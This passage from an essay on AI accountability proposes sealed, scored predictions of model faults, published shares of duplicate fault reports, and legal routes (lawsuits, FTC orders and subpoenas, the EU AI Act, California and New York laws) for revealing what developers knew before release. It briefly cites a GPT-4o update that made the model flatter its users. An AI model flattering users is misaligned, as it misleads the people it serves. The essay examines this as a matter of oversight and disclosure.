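A company could cheat by sealing ten different lists and opening only the one that turned out best, so it would have to announce in advance how many lists it has sealed and when it will open them. It could also pad a list with every fault it can think of. Something similar happened after the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011. According to research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite, companies began to disclose cybersecurity risks whether or not they were exposed to them, and the disclosures became a poorer guide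 to later breaches.

Padding the list stops working if the developer has to give a probability for each entry. Suppose it lists 1,000 faults and outsiders report 50 of them within six months. A judge then adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the outcomes, and a lower score is better.

| What the developer predicts | Score |
|---|---|
| 90 percent for every fault | 770 |
| 5 percent for every fault | 48 |
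| 80 percent for the 50 that appear, 1 percent for the rest | 2 |

Only a developer that knows which faults to expect can get close to zero. Chan suggests that judges also grade the reasoning behind each prediction and look for developers that repeatedly overestimate a model's abilities. He was writing about predictions of test results, where a developer could cheat by secretly running the tests. With a sealed list, however, the developer should run more tests before release.

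The developer could also seal a prediction about faults it has not yet seen. The Good-Turing method described earlier estimates the chance that the next conversation will contain a new kind of fault, but a developer that checks the estimate every day can stop testing on a day when it happens to be low. Li and colleagues have devised an upper limit on this chance that remains valid whenever the developer decides to stop. The developer might seal the prediction that fewer than 1 conversation in 500 will contain a kind of fault missing from its log, then check this against the first month of real use. The limit is reliable only if the test tasks resemble what users do, or differ from it in ways the developer knows.

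### Fault reports that the developer already knew about

Fault reports from outsiders would provide a measure that takes much less work. Software companies routinely mark such reports as duplicates when they already know about the problem. An AI developer could do the same and publish the share of reports marked as duplicates for each model, though none appears to do so regularly.

The share of reports counted as known should include only faults the developer knew about before release. Suppose a company receives 200 reports and marks 120 as already known. If 40 of those describe faults it first learned about from another user after release, it knew about only 80 of the 200 at release, or 40 percent rather than 60. The company may also have an incentive to mark too many reports as known, especially if it pays rewards for new ones. It should therefore have to show an independent reviewer the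 dated log entry for each report it marks as known.

*To Err is AI* (2024) describes a large trial of flaw reporting for language models at DEF CON, a hackers' conference. It also explains that outsiders have done less of this testing than they might have because they have no proper system for reporting flaws and no protection when they report them. Where reporting is difficult or risky, the reports that arrive will be a poor sample of what people have found.

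### What the law can bring out

Companies are unlikely to hand over their logs voluntarily, but courts and governments can demand some of the records.

| Route | Records | From when | Will the public see them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Internal documents, sworn testimony | Once a case reaches the evidence stage | Partly, unless a judge seals them or the parties settle |
| US study of chatbot makers | Assessments before release, complaints, staff concerns | Order of September 2025, covering 2022 onwards | Confidential material only in aggregate or anonymously |
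| US investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic | Documents on safety incidents and safeguards | October 2026 | Probably only if it leads to a lawsuit |
| EU AI Act | Documentation of testing and results, on request | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | No |
| California's SB 53 | Reports on new models; notices of serious incidents | January 2026 | Reports yes, with redactions; incidents only in summary |
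| New York's RAISE Act | Safety plans; notices of serious incidents | January 2027 | Plans yes, with redactions |

Lawsuits can produce the most revealing documents because each side can demand relevant records from the other, but many cases end before that happens. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots* reports that a judge allowed most of the claims to proceed in May 2025, and that the companies agreed to an undisclosed settlement in January 2026. Within a week of the settlement order, a lawyer at Garcia's law firm requested internal records on chatbots and children from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Such records could help show in later cases that companies had reason to expect the harm.

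The FTC may already have much of the material for a matching study. In September, the FTC (2025) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test chatbots that act as companions. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* defines such chatbots broadly enough to include ChatGPT and covers the months before ChatGPT's launch. For the first version of each product and every materially different update, a company has to list the harms it identified before release, the version and date, and the job title of whoever approved it. The company also has to produce users' complaints, with monthly totals by topic, and documents about concerns that its employees raised, including drafts and Slack messages. A company official has to swear to the reply, which is due within 45 days.

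Together, these replies should list the faults that each company knew about before release and those that users reported afterwards. They would not show what companies knew about useful abilities, because the order covers only harmful effects. OpenAI might also argue that the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users was not "materially different", since it had expected the change to be subtle. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), recipients can petition the FTC to limit or cancel such an order, and the FTC can go to court if they do not comply. No report from the study seems to have appeared yet, and when one does, it may give totals for the whole industry without revealing what any one company knew.

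The FTC sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026 as part of an investigation into possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each runs to more than 50 pages and covers internal records of past incidents, The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the agency plans to question top executives and that eight states have separately sued OpenAI. Because investigators will be looking for violations, they may collect every warning that a company ignored but few that it acted on.

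The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep documentation of how they trained and tested each model, including the results. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. The European Commission can request the documents, ask for further information and test a model itself, but it has to protect trade secrets. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that when a serious incident involves a system that the Act classes as high-risk, companies have to inform the authorities but not the public. Developers also don't have to log everything that testers notice, so a company could comply without any record that a member of staff had found the model slightly off.

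California's law makes more information public but covers less. Developers of the most advanced models must publish a report with each new model, and the largest companies must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks. They can redact trade secrets but must keep the full text for five years, so investigators could still obtain it. The law defines a catastrophe as an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. A company could therefore comply without reporting anything about flattery, invented facts or users' dependence on a chatbot.
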